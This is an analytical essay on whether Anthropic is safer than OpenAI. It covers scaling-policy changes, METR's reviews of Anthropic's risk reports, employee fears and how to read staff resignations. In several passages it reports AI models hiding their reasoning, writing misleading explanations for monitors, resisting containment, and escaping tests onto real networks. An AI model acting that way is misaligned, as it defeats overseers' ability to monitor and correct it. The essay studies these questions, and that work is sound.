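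OpenAI's merge-and-assist clause had a similar problem. Each company made a promise when it was easy to keep, then qualified it as the technology neared the point where the promise would matter. An important difference, if Amodei's notes are right, is that he had to discover Microsoft's merger veto for himself, whereas Anthropic announced and explained its change. Staff who mainly wanted honest leaders would find Anthropic's conduct much better, but those who wanted a rule the company would keep under pressure would not.

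### Money and competition

Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. Its annualised revenue was then $14 billion, and Anthropic said this figure had grown tenfold in each of the previous three years.

That same month, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under commercial pressure and that its safety work made things harder. "The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible," he said. He has also said that if Anthropic sat out the race, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company". The new scaling policy appeared a week after Quiroz-Gutierrez reported these remarks. They don't establish that money caused the change, but Amodei's fear of losing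 closely resembles the policy's argument against pausing alone.

Anthropic's founders designed its ownership to limit what investors could demand. That protects the company fairly well from an investor like Microsoft, but it can't stop customers from preferring a stronger model or researchers from wanting to work where the best one is. Altman faced the same kind of competition when he needed money to keep up with Google.

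Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that by September Anthropic was winning the AI race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. It was also expected to tell investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion. Amodei had just published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but objected to letting AI companies regulate themselves. A leading company also has a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down, since that could help it stay ahead.

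### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic's new risk reports gave outsiders something to check. The AI testing group METR reviewed part of the first one in the spring, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version to reflect METR's updated review. That is a small example of outside reviewers influencing what the company tells the public.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"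 and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes this criticism more worrying. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that a model had severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. If one did, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its defences would prevent catastrophic harm. Its confidence therefore depends heavily on noticing such misalignment, or on the model being too weak to act on it, and the models are getting stronger. A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) had rated a similar risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". Holden Karnofsky, one of that report's main writers, had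 once overseen safety from OpenAI's board.

The October review was fairly light, and METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. This makes the review's criticism more credible.

METR then got much more access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research could bring every other danger closer before anyone is ready. Under Anthropic's policy, one sign of danger is AI that doubles the rate of progress. If effective computing power, which reflects both more chips and better methods, normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at double the rate.

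In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold, which was true but less informative than "about two." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

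METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster, which is a legitimate safety reason, but a company protecting its lead would redact the same information.

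Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The point about authority matters more here. METR can read sensitive documents and object to them, as Amodei could at OpenAI in 2019, but it can't stop a launch. Its one advantage over him is that it can publish its conclusions while it still has access.

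### What Anthropic's own staff fear

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced ones hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

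Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These complaints closely resemble those OpenAI's safety staff made in 2024, but this time some came from Anthropic employees. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

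The sources were anonymous, and Mills did not say how many came from each company, so the article can't show which company's staff are more worried. Anthropic has also recruited people who were already afraid of AI, so alarm among its staff is less surprising than it would be elsewhere. But some senior staff have given the same warnings under their own names. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and wrote that AI's builders believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed. At least one of Anthropic's senior safety staff could evidently say something very damaging in public while working there, which few people at OpenAI did before 2024.

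### Is Anthropic safer than OpenAI?

Anthropic could be more careful than OpenAI without changing how anyone else behaves. It could also set a good example and still make the world more dangerous by speeding up the AI race. So it helps to examine Anthropic's caution, its influence on others, and its effect on the race separately, starting with how its caution compares with OpenAI's.

Anthropic has a better record than OpenAI of keeping its safety research going. In February 2026, while Anthropic was publishing a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). OpenAI had created that team to help ensure that AGI benefits everyone.

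Six months later, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, while Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this apparent reversal "a bit of a script flip". But Anthropic had already held Mythos back for four months over similar abilities, so the contrast depends partly on the period compared.

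Holding back a product also doesn't remove the danger inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger system it called Model 2, but used it heavily for coding and producing data.

Both companies disclosed in the summer that models had got out of their tests and into other organisations' computers. In Anthropic's four cases, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected it to the real internet by mistake. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it found the fourth, a January case that the first search had missed, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside group.

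On this evidence, Anthropic has probably accepted more losses for safety than OpenAI and has told outsiders a good deal about its risks. That doesn't show that its models are safer, and comparing the models would require the same reviewers to have the same access at both companies. Amodei proposed something close to this in September, when he called on every leading developer to give embedded outside evaluators the same access as employees and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did.

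### Did its example change other companies?

The scaling policy is the strongest evidence in Anthropic's favor. Competitors adopted similar policies, although Paul Christiano's work outside the companies makes it hard to give Anthropic all the credit. These policies also affected what OpenAI did. In September 2026 it said that Astra had reached a "critical" threshold for hacking, and it limited Astra's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic had handled Mythos in much the same way that spring. OpenAI might have done this anyway to avoid lawsuits or trouble with governments, but it was acting on the kind of threshold that Anthropic had helped make normal.

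Anthropic also supported California's 2025 law on frontier AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Amodei said the company had argued for a stronger version when this was politically risky. A law applies to competitors even if they wouldn't follow Anthropic's example voluntarily. But in October 2026 a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices leaked, and critics said it would override significant parts of state law. According to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft left out some things the company hoped to see in law.

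The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence against the idea that a company can influence its competitors by setting an example, because OpenAI took the work within hours. But if other developers did follow Anthropic when it promised safeguards in 2023, they may find it easier to drop their own promises now that it has withdrawn one in 2026.

### Is the world safer for Anthropic's existence?

In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed charges against Anthropic that included deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing its own chips, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and the weaker scaling policy. Amodei replied that the first three were ordinary business and that the company needed the new policy's flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better, including a letter to Congress that blamed the hacking incidents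 on a misconfiguration rather than on the models' goals. The company later walked back that explanation.

Much of this was ordinary business for a leading AI company, which is why critics object to there being another one. Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic uses that fear to justify staying in the race, and by competing it gives OpenAI and Google more reason to hurry. The size of that effect is much harder to determine. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that until early 2025 three to five companies, all American, could build frontier models. OpenAI and Google would still have been racing each other without Anthropic.

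Amodei's own defence gives a clue to the size of the effect. If Anthropic was several months ahead when it finished Mythos in February 2026, then on the simplest reading it brought that level of ability forward by about that long, and offset some of this by delaying the release. The true figure could be smaller, because many of its researchers would otherwise have sped up work at OpenAI or Google, or larger, because competitors may have sped up earlier in response to Anthropic.

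The benefits are just as hard to add up. They include published interpretability research, some support for regulation, and thresholds that may have helped restrain OpenAI in 2026. Amodei argues that a careful company influences others far more when it is at the frontier. If he is right, Anthropic can't easily have this influence without adding to the race, because both come from building models as strong as anyone's.

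Mowshowitz thinks the verdict on Anthropic depends on how hard the safety problem is. If good engineering and sincere concern are enough to solve it, a company like Anthropic could make a large difference despite its mistakes. If nobody yet knows how to control much more capable models, as some of Anthropic's researchers say, being the most careful company in the race may not be enough.

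## How much a resignation can tell an outsider

Before December 2020, outsiders had little evidence of whether Dario Amodei's group was making OpenAI safer. Its members held senior titles, published papers and came to work, but they would have done the same whether executives were taking their advice or ignoring it. Their resignations showed outsiders that about a dozen people preferred to work elsewhere, but their polite goodbyes gave hardly any indication of whether something had gone wrong or what it was.

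### Influence and acquiescence

In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) described a similar problem in the US government, where he worked on East Asia from 1961 to 1966. Some officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed in their jobs, and their colleagues treated them kindly. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, became an in-house devil's advocate whom the others asked from time to time to argue against escalation. This let Ball feel he had fought for what was right and let the others feel they had given him a full hearing, while the war kept growing. Thomson called this the "domestication of dissenters". He admitted that he got a considerable sense of dignity from being called the "favorite dove" of his own boss at the White House.

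Thomson also described an "effectiveness" trap. An official gives way on one issue to keep his standing for a later one, and can keep doing this indefinitely because there is always another issue ahead. An outsider can't tell an official who is saving his influence for the decision that matters from one who has given up. Even Thomson, with five years of access, couldn't say what Ball had achieved, though he granted that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier.

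Joshua Achiam's nine years at OpenAI can be read in the same two ways. From September 2024 he led a team responsible for keeping the company to its mission. OpenAI dissolved the team in February 2026 and made him chief futurist. *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职* (吕倩, 2026) describes this as a nominal post with no power to review products before launch. *任期不足半年* (秦盛, 2026) reports that he also worked on government regulation with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. Thomson recalled that the White House used doubters to reassure critics of the war, because people who shared the critics' doubts were best at calming them. A suspicious reader could see Achiam's policy work and his testimony for OpenAI as similar reassurance, while a friendlier one could say he spent nine years pressing for safety where it could make a difference, but neither knows what OpenAI would have done without him.

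Achiam's departure didn't settle whether staff can influence OpenAI from within. He said he had no particular reason for leaving and that people could now serve the mission just as well outside a frontier laboratory, but 吕倩's article called his departure typical of the exodus of OpenAI's safety faction.

### Hirschman on leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it from inside, which he called voice. The inside strategy assumes that voice can work. Exit is easier to see than voice but harder to interpret. As Levine notes in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty*, you can count the people leaving, but you can't learn from the count why they left or what would have made them stay.

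Hirschman argued that a credible threat to leave makes complaint more powerful, because managers have something to lose by ignoring it. In 2017, OpenAI executives may have dropped a plan to sell AGI to governments because staff were talking about quitting, which would fit his argument well. The threat works best when leaving is possible but not so easy that people leave without complaining first.

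When leaving is easy, an organisation can also lose its best critics. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though customers could send their goods by truck. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched to trucks, and government money covered the lost income. OpenAI was in a similar position in late 2020. Amodei's group cared more about safety than most of their colleagues and could raise money for their own company, while OpenAI had Microsoft's investment to help it absorb the loss.

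Managers may even be glad to see critics go. Levine points out that many bureaucrats like people to leave, because the workload shrinks and "the most troublesome individuals depart." Amodei had wanted Greg Brockman out, so Brockman was presumably not entirely sorry to see him leave. But a laboratory can replace its critics more easily than a railway can replace customers who care about punctuality, and OpenAI soon had Jan Leike in charge of alignment.

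Loyalty usually delays exit and encourages complaint, because loyal people would rather repair an organisation than abandon it. Hirschman saw that it can delay both when it keeps people from noticing or admitting that things are getting worse. Among OpenAI employees, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who resigned in October 2024, has the best-documented attachment to the company. When it announced itself in December 2015, he stayed up all night writing down his thoughts about it. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he called advising its executives and board on AGI "essentially my dream job". Somebody that attached probably needs more evidence than a new recruit to conclude that the job isn't working. Outsiders can't tell whether loyalty also delayed Brundage's complaints, because his job was to give advice in private.

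Hirschman also argued that people can't fully exit an organization if its output still affects them after they leave. This applies better to AI than to railways, because a customer who switches to trucks no longer suffers from bad trains, while a researcher who leaves OpenAI still lives in a world with its models. Such a researcher may reason that the worse the company becomes, the more it needs them. Hirschman thought this could be a sound reason for staying and also a very good excuse. An outsider therefore can't infer from a worried researcher's staying that the company is doing well.

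Hirschman later added that voice isn't always a burden. The protests after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings reminded him that speaking out can become a "sought-after, fulfilling activity". This makes continued dissent harder to interpret too. A safety researcher may keep arguing because executives are listening, or because arguing feels like the right thing to do, as it apparently did for Ball.

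### An example with invented numbers

Some arithmetic helps to show how far a group resignation should change an outsider's mind. All the percentages here are invented.

Imagine 200 laboratories with worried staff. In 100 of them these insiders have little influence, and in the other 100 they have a lot, so an outsider who picks one at random starts with even odds. Suppose a group walks out of 40 percent of the laboratories where insiders have little influence, and 20 percent of those where they have a lot. That makes 40 exits of the first kind and 20 of the second. If the outsider then learns that a group has left the chosen laboratory, the probability that its insiders had little influence is 40 out of 60, or 67 percent. In symbols:

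P(little influence | exit) = (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.67

The exit raises the outsider's probability that the laboratory is of the first kind from 50 percent to 67 percent, which is useful evidence but far from proof. Years without an exit would be even weaker evidence. If nobody had left, the outsider would be choosing among 60 laboratories of the first kind and 80 of the second, and the probability would fall only to 43 percent.

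The result depends on how often people with real influence would leave anyway. Suppose investors are so keen to fund new AI companies that influential insiders leave 35 percent of the time instead of 20. The probability that someone who left had little influence is then 40 out of 75, or 53 percent, so the outsider learns almost nothing from the exit. Easy funding would presumably lead more of the frustrated insiders to leave too, so the last two rows below also change their figure.

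| Invented case | Exit if insiders have little influence | Exit if they have a lot | Probability of little influence after an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption | 40% | 20% | 67% |
| Easy money tempts only influential insiders | 40% | 35% | 53% |
| Easy money tempts both kinds | 50% | 35% | 59% |
| Leaving is very costly for both kinds | 10% | 2% | 83% |

An outsider can learn more from one resignation that puts a lot of money at risk than from a whole group leaving for something better. The founders of Anthropic found investors within months, so their departure was closer to the second kind. Daniel Kokotajlo's was closer to the first, because he put most of his family's wealth at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

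The example also assumes that only two kinds of laboratory exist, distinguished by insiders' influence. Insiders might have had plenty of influence over research and none over contracts, as Amodei apparently did. They might also have left over credit or a personal feud. Such departures could be about equally common in both kinds of laboratory, which would bring the two exit rates closer together.

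### Eleven people, one decision

AI Business reported in a headline that eleven people left OpenAI to form Anthropic. Because they left to form the same company, their exits shouldn't be treated as independent evidence. On the first assumption, an exit is twice as likely where insiders have little influence, so one exit gives odds of 2 to 1. If the eleven exits were independent, the odds would be 2 to the eleventh power, or 2,048 to 1, and an outsider would be more than 99.9 percent sure that insiders had little influence.

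That calculation would be right only if each person had decided independently, but they planned their exit together. Once Amodei had decided to go, a close colleague might have been 80 percent likely to follow whether or not insiders had influence. A departure that is equally likely in both cases adds no information, so the odds stay at 2 to 1.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, because each follower still had to decide whether OpenAI was worth giving up. Suppose ten people follow one leader, and each is 88 percent likely to do so if insiders have little influence and 80 percent likely if they have a lot. Each follower's departure then multiplies the odds that insiders have little influence by 1.1. Including the leader's resignation, the odds come to about 5 to 1, or 84 percent. That is stronger evidence than one resignation, but far weaker than the 2,048 to 1 that results from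 treating all eleven resignations as independent.

Outsiders at the time had to make this judgment with less information. Paul Christiano had not yet said that his colleagues' departures influenced his own, so his exit must have looked like independent confirmation. A commenter who later returned to the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* noticed that about 90 percent of the people discussed there now worked at Anthropic, which is a good reason to count most of their departures as one decision.

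The exits of 2024, which Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) were uncoordinated, come closer to being separate signals, though not all the way.

### The people who stayed

Most of what outsiders know about safety work inside OpenAI comes from people who left, who have given interviews, testified, and talked to reporters about past disputes. Those who stayed have had less occasion to speak and would risk more by doing so. By August 2022, more of OpenAI's 2020 alignment team had stayed than had left, but there is no comparable body of interviews about why they stayed.

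Insiders' successes are also harder to find than their failures. If a researcher talks an executive out of a bad launch, there is no resignation or news story. Outsiders heard about the plan to sell AGI to governments only years later, and staff may have stopped other plans more quietly. They may equally have kept objections to themselves, which would leave just as little trace. The missing evidence could therefore favour either side, so nobody should assume that OpenAI staff had many hidden successes.

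Jacob Hilton gave the fullest explanation by someone who stayed. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), he called the company a great place to work on reducing existential risk and named seven teams whose work seemed useful for it, from alignment and policy research to security. He thought OpenAI's leaders understood the danger and that their alignment work was much more than a token effort. He thought they disagreed with outside safety researchers largely on questions of fact. The leaders thought AI was more likely to improve gradually, were more hopeful about solving alignment through experiments on capable models, and worried more about malicious people getting AGI. Hilton expected them to change their minds if the evidence against them was clear enough.

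That is a coherent case for working from within. If the people in charge are mistaken about facts, researchers who produce better evidence can change what the company does, even without a veto. But better evidence helps little if executives don't keep their promises, which was Amodei's complaint. Hilton also didn't give an example of a major decision the leaders had reversed after seeing new evidence. He has since withdrawn many of these opinions, and two of the colleagues he thanked for comments on the draft, Leike and Kokotajlo, resigned in 2024 and publicly criticised the company.

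Other safety staff joined just after Amodei's group left. Jan Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind, where he worked on RLHF and a related method, recursive reward modelling (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). He already had a good job, so his move is some evidence that a well-informed researcher still thought OpenAI worth joining. But he was also taking over a team that Christiano had just left, and an unusually good vacancy can attract people to a company they have doubts about. Rosie Campbell joined in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for the API, work that had hardly existed before OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.

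Trust in the leaders was another reason to stay. Four days after the board fired Sam Altman, Voss (2023), an OpenAI employee, posted, "I feel safe expressing myself to leadership." Voss urged the board to consider the value the company had created for millions of people, and chose "to continue building with these excellent leaders". One person replied that Voss's profit participation units, OpenAI's version of shares, must matter too, since no employee would want to lose money even for the sake of colleagues on the alignment team.

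The reply is unkind, but financial interest is a fair reason to discount both praise from current staff and criticism from Anthropic's founders, whose shares are worth more if customers distrust OpenAI. Having a financial interest doesn't make either side wrong. Voss may well have felt safe speaking up while others didn't, because people in different jobs disagree with the chief executive about different things.

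### What career advisers made of it

People deciding whether to join a laboratory needed an answer even though the evidence was poor. In June 2023, two and a half years after Amodei left OpenAI, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, published a review of jobs at leading AI laboratories. It listed the chance to shape a laboratory's approach and excellent experience for later work as benefits, and warned that some roles could do substantial harm. The departures had evidently not persuaded the best-known adviser in the field that insiders had no influence. That isn't surprising, since Anthropic was by then one of the laboratories a reader might join.

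80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?* described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "reasonably inclined towards safety" but added that "we're not really sure". It declined to say which of the three companies people should work for and told readers to put effort into forming their own views, which was hard for readers with no friends inside.

In May 2024, the advisers at 80,000 Hours became more cautious about jobs at frontier AI companies. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) attributed the change to events of the previous year and summed up the new view as "it's complicated", meaning that the answer depended on the role, the kind of work and the company. The advisers still suggested these companies in several of their career guides because, they said, a lot of important safety, governance and security work takes place there. That reason holds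 even if insiders can't change a company's decisions, provided their research is useful.

Specialists disagreed even more. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* asked eleven experts whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that makes AI more capable, the sort of work Tom Brown did on GPT-3. One wished laboratories would slow down somewhat. Another thought the arguments on both sides were about equally strong, and a third thought there was no plan for keeping AGI from destroying the world.

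*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post, flatly advises engineers against working at frontier laboratories, even on safety. Its writer didn't expect one more researcher to improve the odds much, "even if they manage to resist the oppressive weight of subtle and unsubtle incentives". Anyone who did discover something important might also be bound by an agreement not to share it outside the company.

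The point about incentives is Thomson's trap again, and Kokotajlo's belief that he should have left OpenAI sooner gives it some support. The point about one more researcher is less convincing as a general rule, given what happened to OpenAI's interpretability work when Chris Olah left. Few applicants can expect to be as important as Olah, though, and they can't infer from his influence over research whether they could stop a launch. They could learn more about that by asking their interviewers what decision someone in the same job last changed.
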